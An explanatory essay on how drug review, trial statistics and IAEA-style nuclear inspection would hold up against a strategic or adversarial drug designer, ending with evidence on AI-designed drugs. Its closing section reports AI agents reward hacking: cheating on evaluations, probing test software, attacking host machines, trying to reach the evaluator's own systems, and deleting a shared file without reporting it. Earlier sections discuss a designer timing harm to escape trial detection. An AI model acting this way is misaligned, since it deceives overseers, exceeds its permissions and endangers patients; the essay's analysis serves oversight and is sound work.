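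The method that solved the lottery case is harder to use on medicines. Once investigators had the right machine, they could read its instructions and run it again with identical results. A chemist can measure very precisely what a tablet contains, but cannot fully predict from that what it will do in a patient. It is still worth keeping samples from trials and commercial batches, as Wisconsin kept its lottery machine in storage, so that investigators can return to them when they have a better idea of what to look for.

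Investigators would also need a reason to start looking. Tipton's scheme left a trail because someone had to buy a ticket and claim the money. An adversarial designer who wanted only to cause harm would have no prize to claim, so the first sign of trouble would probably come from the patients.

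## What statistics can and cannot do about a strategic sponsor

Clinical trials measure what happens to patients, and they also cost a lot of money. Statisticians have worked out when that cost discourages companies from testing bad drugs, using a theory called principal-agent hypothesis testing. It treats drug review as a game between a regulator who sets the rules and a sponsor who responds to them. The theory is the main formal account of a self-interested sponsor, and its assumptions are explicit, so it is fairly easy to see which protections disappear when the sponsor wants something other than money.

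### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that companies choose which drugs to test. In economics, the principal is the party who sets the terms and the agent is the party who responds to them. Here the regulator is the principal and the sponsor is the agent. The regulator wants only effective drugs on the market but cannot identify them without a trial. The sponsor knows more about the drug than the regulator does and wants to make a profit.

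Let C be the cost of the trial and R the profit that approval would bring, before subtracting C. Let α be the false-approval rate, the chance that a useless drug passes by luck. A sponsor that tests a useless drug can expect to gain, on average,

αR − C.

The trial is worth running only if αR exceeds C.

A trial usually counts as a success if the drug beats the placebo and a useless drug would give such an extreme result, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Half of those flukes favor the placebo, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial (α = 0.025). Suppose the trial costs $50 million. If approval would bring in $1 billion, the expected return on a useless drug is $25 million, so the sponsor would lose $25 million on average and doesn't run the trial. If approval would bring in $4 billion, the expected return is $100 million, so the sponsor runs it. The sponsor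 breaks even if approval would bring in $2 billion.

The false-approval rate therefore affects which drugs companies submit as well as which ones pass. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a $10 million trial passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the makers of useless drugs lose $5 million on average, so they stay out and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial stays the same, they gain $40 million on average and enter. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

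The next table gives the break-even profit for a $50 million programme of trials under four rules. Bates and colleagues use three of them as simplified versions of FDA practice. The third row is the single trial from the example above.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a useless drug passes | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both of which must succeed | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, judged at the stricter 1% level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
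| One trial, judged at the usual 5% level | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Two trials, either of which may succeed | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial.

The single-trial rows became more important in February 2026, when two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence, which can include animal studies or data on related drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Even before this policy, the FDA had most often approved new drugs on the basis of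 one study since 2017 (Kaplan, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*).

If the FDA judged the one trial at the usual level and the supporting evidence added nothing, the break-even profit would fall from $80 billion to $2 billion. The real change is probably smaller. Bates and colleagues cite a review of drugs approved on a single trial between 2012 and 2016, outside cancer and rare diseases. All had p-values below 0.005, meaning a useless drug would produce a result that extreme less than 0.5% of the time. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the FDA can also still ask for a second trial, for instance if it is unclear how the drug works or the first trial had a flaw.

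Bates and colleagues assumed a low trial cost because a company that is bluffing would run the cheapest trial it could. Other estimates put the average cost of Phase III above $250 million, which would raise the break-even profit for one ordinary trial to more than $10 billion. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

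### Taking the profit out of bluffing

The regulator can remove the incentive by setting the false-approval rate, α, below C/R. In the example with the $10 million trial and the $1 billion profit, cutting α from 5% to 0.5% is enough. But the regulator may not know R, and a stricter test also rejects more of the drugs that work.

Bates and colleagues propose limiting the profit instead. A sponsor that pays C for a trial would receive a licence to earn up to a cap, which would depend on how strong the evidence was. The regulator would accept any formula for the cap that averages no more than C when the drug is useless. A sponsor that knew its drug was useless would then have no reason to run the trial.

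A formula meets this condition exactly when it equals C times an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. The simplest e-value is 1/α when the trial succeeds and zero when it fails. For a useless drug, it averages α × 1/α, or 1. With α at 0.025, the sponsor of a successful $50 million trial would receive a licence for 40 times the trial's cost, or $2 billion.

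A company that expected to make $4 billion would find that cap too low. It could choose a stricter test, with α at 0.0125, and receive a cap of $4 billion if it passed. Bates and colleagues prove that a company with an effective drug does best by choosing an all-or-nothing test with α equal to C/R. The companies with the most to gain therefore choose the strictest tests, and the regulator does not need to know R.

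The cap need not reduce a company's profit from a good drug by much. The e-values of successive patients multiply, so the evidence for an effective drug grows exponentially with the size of the trial, and the cap rises with it, soon exceeding anything the company could earn. Bates and colleagues also prove that only contracts of this type protect a regulator who doesn't know how many of the candidate drugs are useless. Under any other contract, some useless drugs would be profitable to test, and if nearly all candidates were like that, the regulator would do more harm than good. But the FDA does not cap profits, so this is a proposal for a different system.

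### Uncertain sponsors and trials that stop early

Companies rarely know for certain that a drug is useless. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, let the sponsor have only a private estimate, q, of the chance that it is. If an effective drug always passes, the sponsor enters when

(qα + 1 − q) × R ≥ C.

With α at 0.025, a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, this holds for any q up to about 97%. A company that was certain its drug was useless would still stay out, but one that was 97% sure would run the trial. If every sponsor were that pessimistic, about 49% of the drugs that passed would be useless. Deterrence is therefore much weaker against drugs a company merely doubts than against drugs it knows are useless.

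Most companies also dislike risk, which helps the regulator. A company that minds losing $200 million more than it values gaining the same amount needs better odds before it enters. Shi and colleagues calculated the largest share of approved drugs that could be ineffective, assuming that a trial programme costs $200 million and that an ineffective drug earns at most $800 million in profit on average. For drugs that would be worth $50 billion if they worked, the limit with one trial at the stricter level is 56% if sponsors are indifferent to risk and 31% if they are strongly averse to it. If two trials must succeed, the limits fall to 13.5% and 5.1%. The true shares could be far lower.

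Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, ask which threshold a regulator should choose if it also cares about losing effective drugs. They show that at a critical threshold, a company whose drug is no better than the current treatment just breaks even. Makers of worse drugs already stay out at that point, so a lower, stricter threshold would only drive away makers of good drugs. The best threshold is therefore at or above the critical one.

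Hossain and colleagues then calculated the critical threshold for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. It was close to the familiar 0.05 at roughly the median revenue, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for a cancer drug that brings in about $5 billion. They take this as a sign that their model roughly captures the economics of drug approval. The evidence is weak, because they used rough public figures for costs and revenues and did not check whether the approved drugs worked.

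Their model also lets the sponsor choose the size of the trial. A company whose drug is worse than the current treatment picks the smallest trial the regulator allows, because chance is more likely to make the drug look better in a small trial. A small trial is also less likely to reveal a rare harm, so a minimum size is useful against more than one kind of sponsor.

A regulator can also learn what a company privately believes from what it chooses. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, design a menu of tests, each with its own threshold, entry cost and reward. They set the terms so that confident and doubtful companies prefer different tests, and each company gets the threshold the regulator would have given it had the regulator known its beliefs.

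The newest work deals with trials that companies can stop or extend as results come in, which gives a useless drug more chances to pass by luck. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, a company that runs five separate trials and needs only one success has a false-approval rate of 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. Repeatedly testing the same data as it accumulates also raises the rate, but less steeply.

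*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes contracts under which a sponsor cannot profit on average from a useless drug, no matter when the sponsor decides to stop. One version pays the sponsor when the regulator's running score of the evidence first reaches set levels. The chance that a useless drug's score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. Suppose the sponsor pays $50 million to enter, earns $250 million when the score first reaches 10 and earns another $2.5 billion when it first reaches 100. If the drug is useless, each payment is worth at most $25 million on average, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost.

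*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) addresses the opposite mistake, where a company gives up on a promising drug because testing it is too expensive. It proposes that the regulator refund part of the cost of a trial that ends in approval. In simulations based on antibiotic data, this scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with ordinary fixed trials. The paper models whether a drug works and treats safety as an extension.

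Conditional approval lets a firm sell a drug while the confirmatory trial is still running, as Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*. The firm keeps what it earns in that period even if the trial fails, so it has less to lose by testing a doubtful drug.

### A sponsor who values the harm

All of these schemes work by making a bad drug unprofitable. Suppose instead that the sponsor wants the drug to hurt people. Let H be the largest sum it would pay for the harm the drug would do on the market, and let P be the chance of approval. The sponsor now enters if

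P × (R + H) > C.

For an ordinary company, H is zero, or negative if it fears lawsuits. As H grows, the other terms matter less. Even if a regulator capped the profit at zero, the sponsor would still enter if PH exceeded C. The regulator could also lower P, but it does not know H. If H has no upper limit, only a P of zero is low enough, which means approving nothing.

P can also be large. The false-approval rate applies to useless drugs, but an adversarial designer could offer a drug that treats the disease well and does harm that the trial fails to detect. That drug would be as likely to be approved as any other effective drug. If that chance is 80%, as in the example from Bates and colleagues, a sponsor that valued the harm at more than $62.5 million would pay for a $50 million trial even if the drug earned it nothing. A stricter threshold would lower the chances of the harmful drug and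 of an equally effective drug from an honest sponsor by the same amount, so no threshold can separate them.

Some of the refinements would help such a sponsor. Bates and colleagues assume that the regulator gains from every effective drug, and gains at least as much when the sponsor may sell more of it. That assumption justifies rewarding strong evidence with a larger licence, but with this sponsor a larger licence would expose more patients to the drug. A sponsor who didn't care about money would choose the test with the best chance of approval from the menu, and the regulator would mistake this for confidence in the drug. The refund proposed by Artola Velasco and colleagues would cover part of the designer's costs. Conditional approval would put the drug on sale before the confirmatory trial had finished.

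The theory deals with a different opponent, so none of this is a mistake in it. Hossain and colleagues describe the behaviour they model as "not inherently malicious". In the 2025 paper on menus, Shi and colleagues state that sponsors can only decide whether to take part and cannot directly alter a test's outcome.

The cost of a trial still keeps out anyone who cannot raise the money, but the designer may not be the one who pays. If an honest company tests a drug that an AI system designed, the company compares αR with C as usual, without considering H.

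### What random assignment measures

The trial itself does not lose its value in the same way. Researchers assign treatments at random, so the drug and placebo groups have roughly equal numbers of older people, smokers and people with weak hearts, as well as people with traits that nobody has thought to measure. If the two groups fare differently, the cause is either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

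Suppose 15,000 people take the drug, another 15,000 take the placebo, and 300 die in the first group and 150 in the second. If the drug had no effect on survival, the groups would typically differ by about 21 deaths by chance. The actual difference of 150 is about seven times that, so the drug is almost certainly killing people.

This reasoning does not require the designer to be honest, the sponsor to fear a loss, or anyone to understand how the drug works. The designer may know far more about the drug than the regulator does, but cannot predict which patients will be assigned to receive it. Random assignment is therefore a defence that works without trusting the drug's maker, provided that someone assigns patients honestly and records both groups' outcomes in the same way, so it matters who runs the trial.

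A trial also measures harms that nobody predicted. The old purity tests for heparin could detect only the impurities on their list, but a trial's count of deaths includes deaths from any cause.

### How many patients it takes

Random assignment cannot reveal a harm that does not occur in the trial. If a drug harms a share p of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with n treated patients contains no case is

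(1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np).

In a trial that treats 15,000 people, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 should produce about 15 cases, and the chance of seeing none is about one in three million. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 should produce 1.5 cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 22%.

If the trial finds no cases, the same formula gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result, which is the rate that would produce no cases 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, or about 1 in 5,000 for 15,000 people.

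| People treated | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 22% | 86% | 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15,000 | About 1 in 3 million | 22% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 30,000 | Less than 1 in a trillion | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures are the same for an honest error and a deliberate one, as long as the people in the trial run the same risk as the people who take the drug later. The trial then limits how much damage a designer could do, and there would be no such limit without it. The damage could still be serious. If a trial of 15,000 people showed no cases of a harm and 10 million people went on to take the drug, a harm at the limit of 1 in 5,000 would affect 2,000 of them.

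The FDA's new default could weaken this protection. Suppose a sponsor would once have run two trials with 7,500 treated patients each, and now runs only one. The chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm rises from 22% to 47%. A single trial with 15,000 treated patients would keep it at 22%, so for rare harms the total number of patients matters more than the number of trials. One commentator told BioSpace that even a large, well-controlled trial might not show all the risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol, which many people would take.

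### Seeing a case and blaming the drug

The table shows only whether a case occurs. Someone still has to work out that the drug caused it, which is harder when the same illness is common among people who do not take the drug.

In the earlier example, the harm affects 1 in 1,000 people who take the drug, and each group has 15,000. If the illness is otherwise almost unknown, the trial might find 15 cases in the treated group and none in the other. If the drug had not caused them, the chance that all 15 would fall in the treated group would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000, so investigators would have good reason to suspect the drug.

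Now suppose that 1% of people get the illness without taking the drug. The placebo group would have about 150 cases and the treated group about 165. Chance alone typically produces a gap of 17 or 18 cases, so the 15 extra cases would not stand out. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 1.1% at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 163,000 people in each group.

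A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would often appear as a single case among 15,000 treated patients. Even if a placebo group of the same size had no cases, this would be weak evidence that the drug caused the harm, because a single unrelated case has an even chance of falling in the treated group.

Looking at many illnesses at once creates false alarms. If reviewers compared the groups on 1,000 independent kinds of medical event, and flagged any difference that had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, they could expect about 50 flagged results from a harmless drug. They have to discount most such results, and may discount a real harm along with them. A doctor who recognises an unusual pattern can sometimes detect harm better than a statistical count can, as the hospital that first reported the heparin reactions did.

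### Outside the trial

A trial is evidence about the period it lasted, the kinds of people who took part and the conditions in which they took the drug. To apply the result to other people or a longer period, regulators have to assume that the drug will act in much the same way. Random assignment doesn't support that assumption, because it only makes the two groups inside the trial comparable.

Let s be the risk that a participant runs during the trial, as a fraction of the risk that an average patient will run over the whole time the drug is in use. The chance that the trial contains at least one case is then

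1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ.

A trial with 15,000 treated patients is almost certain to contain a case of a 1-in-1,000 harm when s is one half. When s is one tenth, the trial has a 22% chance of missing the harm. When s is zero, it will miss the harm no matter how many patients it treats.

Honest errors are not designed to escape detection in the trial, so some cause harm mostly within its limits and others mostly outside them. An adversarial designer with the ability assumed here would aim for an s of zero, so that none of the harm occurred in the trial. The designer might fail, and every case that did occur in the trial would count against the drug.

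Adding patients of the same kind for the same length of time increases n but does not change s. A longer trial, or one with a wider range of patients, can increase s. If the designer knew the protocol, extending the trial is most useful when it goes beyond what the designer expected.

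## Nuclear safeguards: inspection that presumes cheating

Nuclear inspectors have long had to plan for an opponent who knows the protocol. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them to the IAEA, much as a drug sponsor submits an application, but the inspectors plan for the possibility that a capable government has forged the accounts.

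The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a country might hide the removal of nuclear material. It could falsify records, tamper with cameras, obstruct inspectors, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Some of these resemble the tricks of the generic drug makers who switched samples before FDA investigators arrived.

The inspection rules the IAEA wrote between 1988 and 1995 assume that any country might already be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. The agency's analysts trace the technical routes to a bomb without judging whether the government intends to build one. Inspectors can therefore visit Canada or Japan without accusing either of wanting a bomb. Under its 1991 fraud policy, by contrast, the FDA needs signs of misconduct before it questions a company's data.

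### How much, and how soon

According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an inspector wants to deter cheating and, failing that, to detect it as quickly and with as high a probability as possible. The IAEA quantifies this using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors at a plant aim to check enough to conclude that one significant quantity has not gone missing.

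The deadline depends on how quickly a country could make weapon parts from the material. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

Inspectors start with a plant's accounts. They take the nuclear material it had at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what is there at the end. The remainder, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero, because every measurement has error. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and the total was uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kg. A slow theft within that margin could go unnoticed, just as a few extra cases of a common illness can go unnoticed in a drug trial.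 The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on accounts alone.

### Measuring, sealing and watching

Inspectors measure the material with their own instruments and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. They can separately measure the heat, neutrons and gamma rays that plutonium gives off, and chemists can dissolve a sample and analyse its isotopes. Because these tests are orthogonal, a dummy would have to be very like plutonium to pass them all. Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow, so an inspector with a special viewer can pick out dummies from above the pool.

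Measuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors use seals and cameras to keep an old measurement valid. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Some seals carry unique markings that inspectors check later, while others contain electronics that record each opening. The IAEA calls what the seals and cameras preserve "continuity of knowledge". The American lotteries lacked it when they relied on a certificate for software that Eddie Tipton had since replaced.

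In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

### Twenty containers out of a hundred

Even so, inspectors can't measure everything, and someone has to choose what they will check. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium each. To get 8 kg, a cheat must empty five of them and fill them with something else. The inspectors have time to measure 20. If they choose at random, the chance that they miss all five is

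(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

The inspectors therefore find at least one falsified container with probability 0.68. If the cheat knows which 20 containers they will check, the cheat empties five of the others and the probability is zero. A cheat who knows only ten of the 20 can still avoid those, which cuts the probability to 0.45.

Now suppose that nobody is cheating, but a clerk has mislabelled five containers at random. Inspectors who always check the first 20 on the shelf, and announce this a month ahead, still find at least one mistake with probability 0.68, because the announcement doesn't change where the mistakes are. Secrecy adds nothing, and random choice helps only if the mistakes happen to cluster where the inspectors never look. The FDA therefore loses little by announcing its trial inspections, as long as it is looking for honest errors.

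Inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their sample. A cheat who gets the 8 kg by emptying containers must empty at least five, so the inspectors would have to check 45 to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. A cheat could instead take 80 g from each of the 100 containers, leaving each 5% short. The inspectors could then check fewer containers but would need a more precise instrument.

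### When to visit

Timing is a similar problem. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes models in which the inspector looks for a scheme that makes obeying the rules the better choice, assuming that anyone who breaks them will do so strategically. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and faces an operator who can count the visits.

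The smallest case has two months and one visit. The operator gains 1 by cheating once without being caught, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for behaving. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the month, the operator does best to wait, then cheat in the second month if the visit came in the first and behave otherwise. This earns 0.5 on average, whereas cheating in the first month averages 0.

The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/3, according to von Stengel's formula. The operator's expected gain is then 1/3, whether the operator cheats at once (2/3 − 1/3) or waits. Holding the visit back more often cuts that gain from 1/2 to 1/3 without adding any visits.

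Von Stengel also shows that an inspector can benefit from announcing the probabilities and committing to them. If being caught is worse for the operator than complying, the operator then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Only the dates have to stay secret. The FDA could likewise publish the odds of a surprise test without weakening the test, provided companies can't tell when the year's last one is over. The IAEA makes random inspections at short notice in countries where conditions allow.

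### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Random selection can detect cheating only in the places inspectors select from. Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites where it had declared nuclear material, chiefly the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found that material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the routine inspections did not cover.

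In terms of the earlier example, Iraq had a second, undeclared store. The inspectors could have measured all 100 containers in the first one and found nothing wrong. The safeguards were designed to catch a state taking material from its declared stock, but Iraq mostly worked outside that stock.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A country that adopts the protocol tells the agency about its uranium mines and its trade in specified equipment, among other things, and gives inspectors access to more places.

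Environmental samples also help inspectors detect undeclared work. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and the particles it picks up can show that someone enriched uranium in the building. The IAEA analyses these samples in its own laboratory and in a network of approved laboratories in member countries. When several laboratories analyse the same sample separately, a mistake or a bribe at one of them is less likely to determine the result.

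By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, of which 144 also had Additional Protocols. A country must have a protocol before the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). For most other countries, it can conclude only that the material they declared remains in peaceful use. For a few, it draws no conclusion. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had an old agreement for small quantities of nuclear material that the IAEA considers too weak to support any conclusion.

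### Iran since June 2025

Access is now the system's most serious problem. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its declared sites. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

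The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in September, and the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. Iran ended the September agreement on 20 November. Further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again until June, when they resumed only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

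Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, nearly all of which the agency had verified. The stockpile contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A country might need only one to three weeks to turn uranium in this form into weapon parts. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile for about 17 months. Satellite images showed regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they can't show what is inside.

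Iran told the IAEA in February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors were ready to return, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The case shows how much safeguards depend on access, but it is weak evidence about how well they catch a cheat under normal conditions, because war interrupted the inspections and Iran's refusal has prolonged the gap.

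The International Atomic Energy Agency has not treated a lack of evidence as proof of compliance. In January 2026, it warned Iran that without access it could not rule out diversion of the nuclear material. In the heparin case, by contrast, the FDA gave its best rating to inspections of two suppliers that had denied its inspectors full access.

### Safeguards beside drug review

| Safeguards | Nearest equivalent in drug review | What is missing |
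|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The size of a trial, which limits how rare a harm it can detect | An agreed amount of harm that must not get through |
| Deadline for detection | Rules on reporting problems after approval | A deadline that starts before anyone suspects the drug |
| Independent measurement | The FDA's own tests of drugs on sale | Similar tests of most of the evidence before approval |
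| Seals and cameras | Signed records and stored samples | Proof that nobody switched the sample or invented the entry |
| Random visits at short notice | Inspections chosen by risk, often announced | Uncertainty about where and when inspectors will come |
| Environmental samples and several laboratories | Orthogonal tests, as with heparin | Routine use before there is a suspicion |
| Additional Protocol | Public registration of trials | A similar list of laboratory and animal studies |

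A government could fill several of these gaps with money and new rules. Drug regulators also have an advantage over the IAEA. They can withhold approval when a company refuses an inspection, whereas Iran keeps its uranium during a dispute over inspections.

The main difference, which is harder to remove, is that nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for. No government can change the physical properties of uranium-235 and plutonium, and there are only so many technical routes to a bomb. Even in Iraq, the inspectors were looking for the right thing, but in the wrong places. Drug reviewers facing an adversarial designer would not know what the harm was or which measurement would reveal it.

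The probability of 0.68 depended on this knowledge, because it assumed the inspectors would recognise every falsified container they measured. If they recognised only one in ten, their chance of finding one would fall to about 10%. If they recognised none, their chance would be zero even if they checked all 100.

A cheat might empty five of the 100 containers in a nuclear store, so it matters which ones the inspectors open. But if a factory makes a designer's drug correctly, every tablet has the same design, and choosing tablets at random does not help a regulator detect a harmful one. The regulator would have to vary the tests instead, and without knowing which harm to look for, it could not calculate how many tests would be enough. Counting deaths and serious illnesses in a randomised trial is the closest medicine comes to a test that does not require this knowledge.

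## AI as the designer: evidence and dispute

The designers in the earlier cases were all people. AI systems now help design medicines, and researchers have begun to measure how AI systems behave when tested. But researchers have mostly tested chatbots and coding agents, while the medicines come mostly from specialised chemistry software, so neither the tests nor the medicines show directly how an AI drug designer would respond to drug review.

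### How much of a medicine AI designs today

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Few such drugs have reached human trials. Those that have passed Phase I more often than other drugs, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that this lead may not last. One of the better-known candidates, Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

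A drug may be called "AI-designed" because a model ranked existing compounds, improved a molecule that chemists had chosen, or proposed a new one. The model may also have selected the target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. Three of the most advanced candidates differ a good deal in how AI was used.

| Medicine | Stage in late 2026 | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis | FDA review | Helped physics simulations assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target |
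| Rentosertib, a pill for scarring of the lungs | Phase III in China | Chose the target and generated the molecule |
| GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma | Two Phase III trials | Optimised the antibody to bind tightly and last longer in the body |

The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. If the FDA approves it, some news outlets will probably call it the first AI drug. The head of research at Nimbus, which discovered it, has already said this is "not the term I would use".

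Rentosertib has a better claim to being designed by AI. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how one AI method identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated a molecule to block it. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate for further testing. The company, Insilico Medicine, then tested the drug in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers.

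In a later trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* adds that a gain of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients, and that nobody on the highest dose had a serious reaction linked to the drug. These results are encouraging about the benefit but are weak evidence of safety. Even if all 71 patients had taken the drug and none had experienced a particular harm, that harm could still affect about 1 patient in 24. The Phase III trial has about 320 patients, and results are expected in late 2029.

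Some older claims about AI design were exaggerated. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts criticism of a much-cited early compound whose makers relied on substantial prior knowledge of the target and left the time spent building the model out of their timeline. The same review discusses halicin, an antibiotic candidate that a neural network found by screening large collections of compounds rather than by designing a new one.

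The approved vaccine closest to being designed by AI is probably SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. Researchers at the University of Washington designed its protein particle by computer, but they directed the work closely and largely used software that calculates how proteins fold and fit together.

No AI system is publicly known to have designed a medicine to do harm. This is only mildly reassuring, since AI has had few chances to do so and investigators might mistake deliberate harm for an honest error. But people still decide which of an AI's molecules to make and test, and a program that only ranks or generates molecules need not have any aims involving patients. The worry is mainly about more general systems, which can plan, use tools and work out how people will judge the result.

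### Aiming at the test

General systems of this kind sometimes try to get a passing result instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety company Gray Swan, shows how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks across 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

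Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent met the stated goal but caused damage in the process, though nothing suggests it wanted to hurt the other team.

The worst model's cheating rate is nearly eighty times the best model's, so cheating is not an inevitable result of building a capable model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, which makes the low scores more convincing. But a low rate on 25 scenarios does not guarantee a low rate on a task as different as designing a drug.

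The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating had cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

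The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two models by about two percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated. It regards the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

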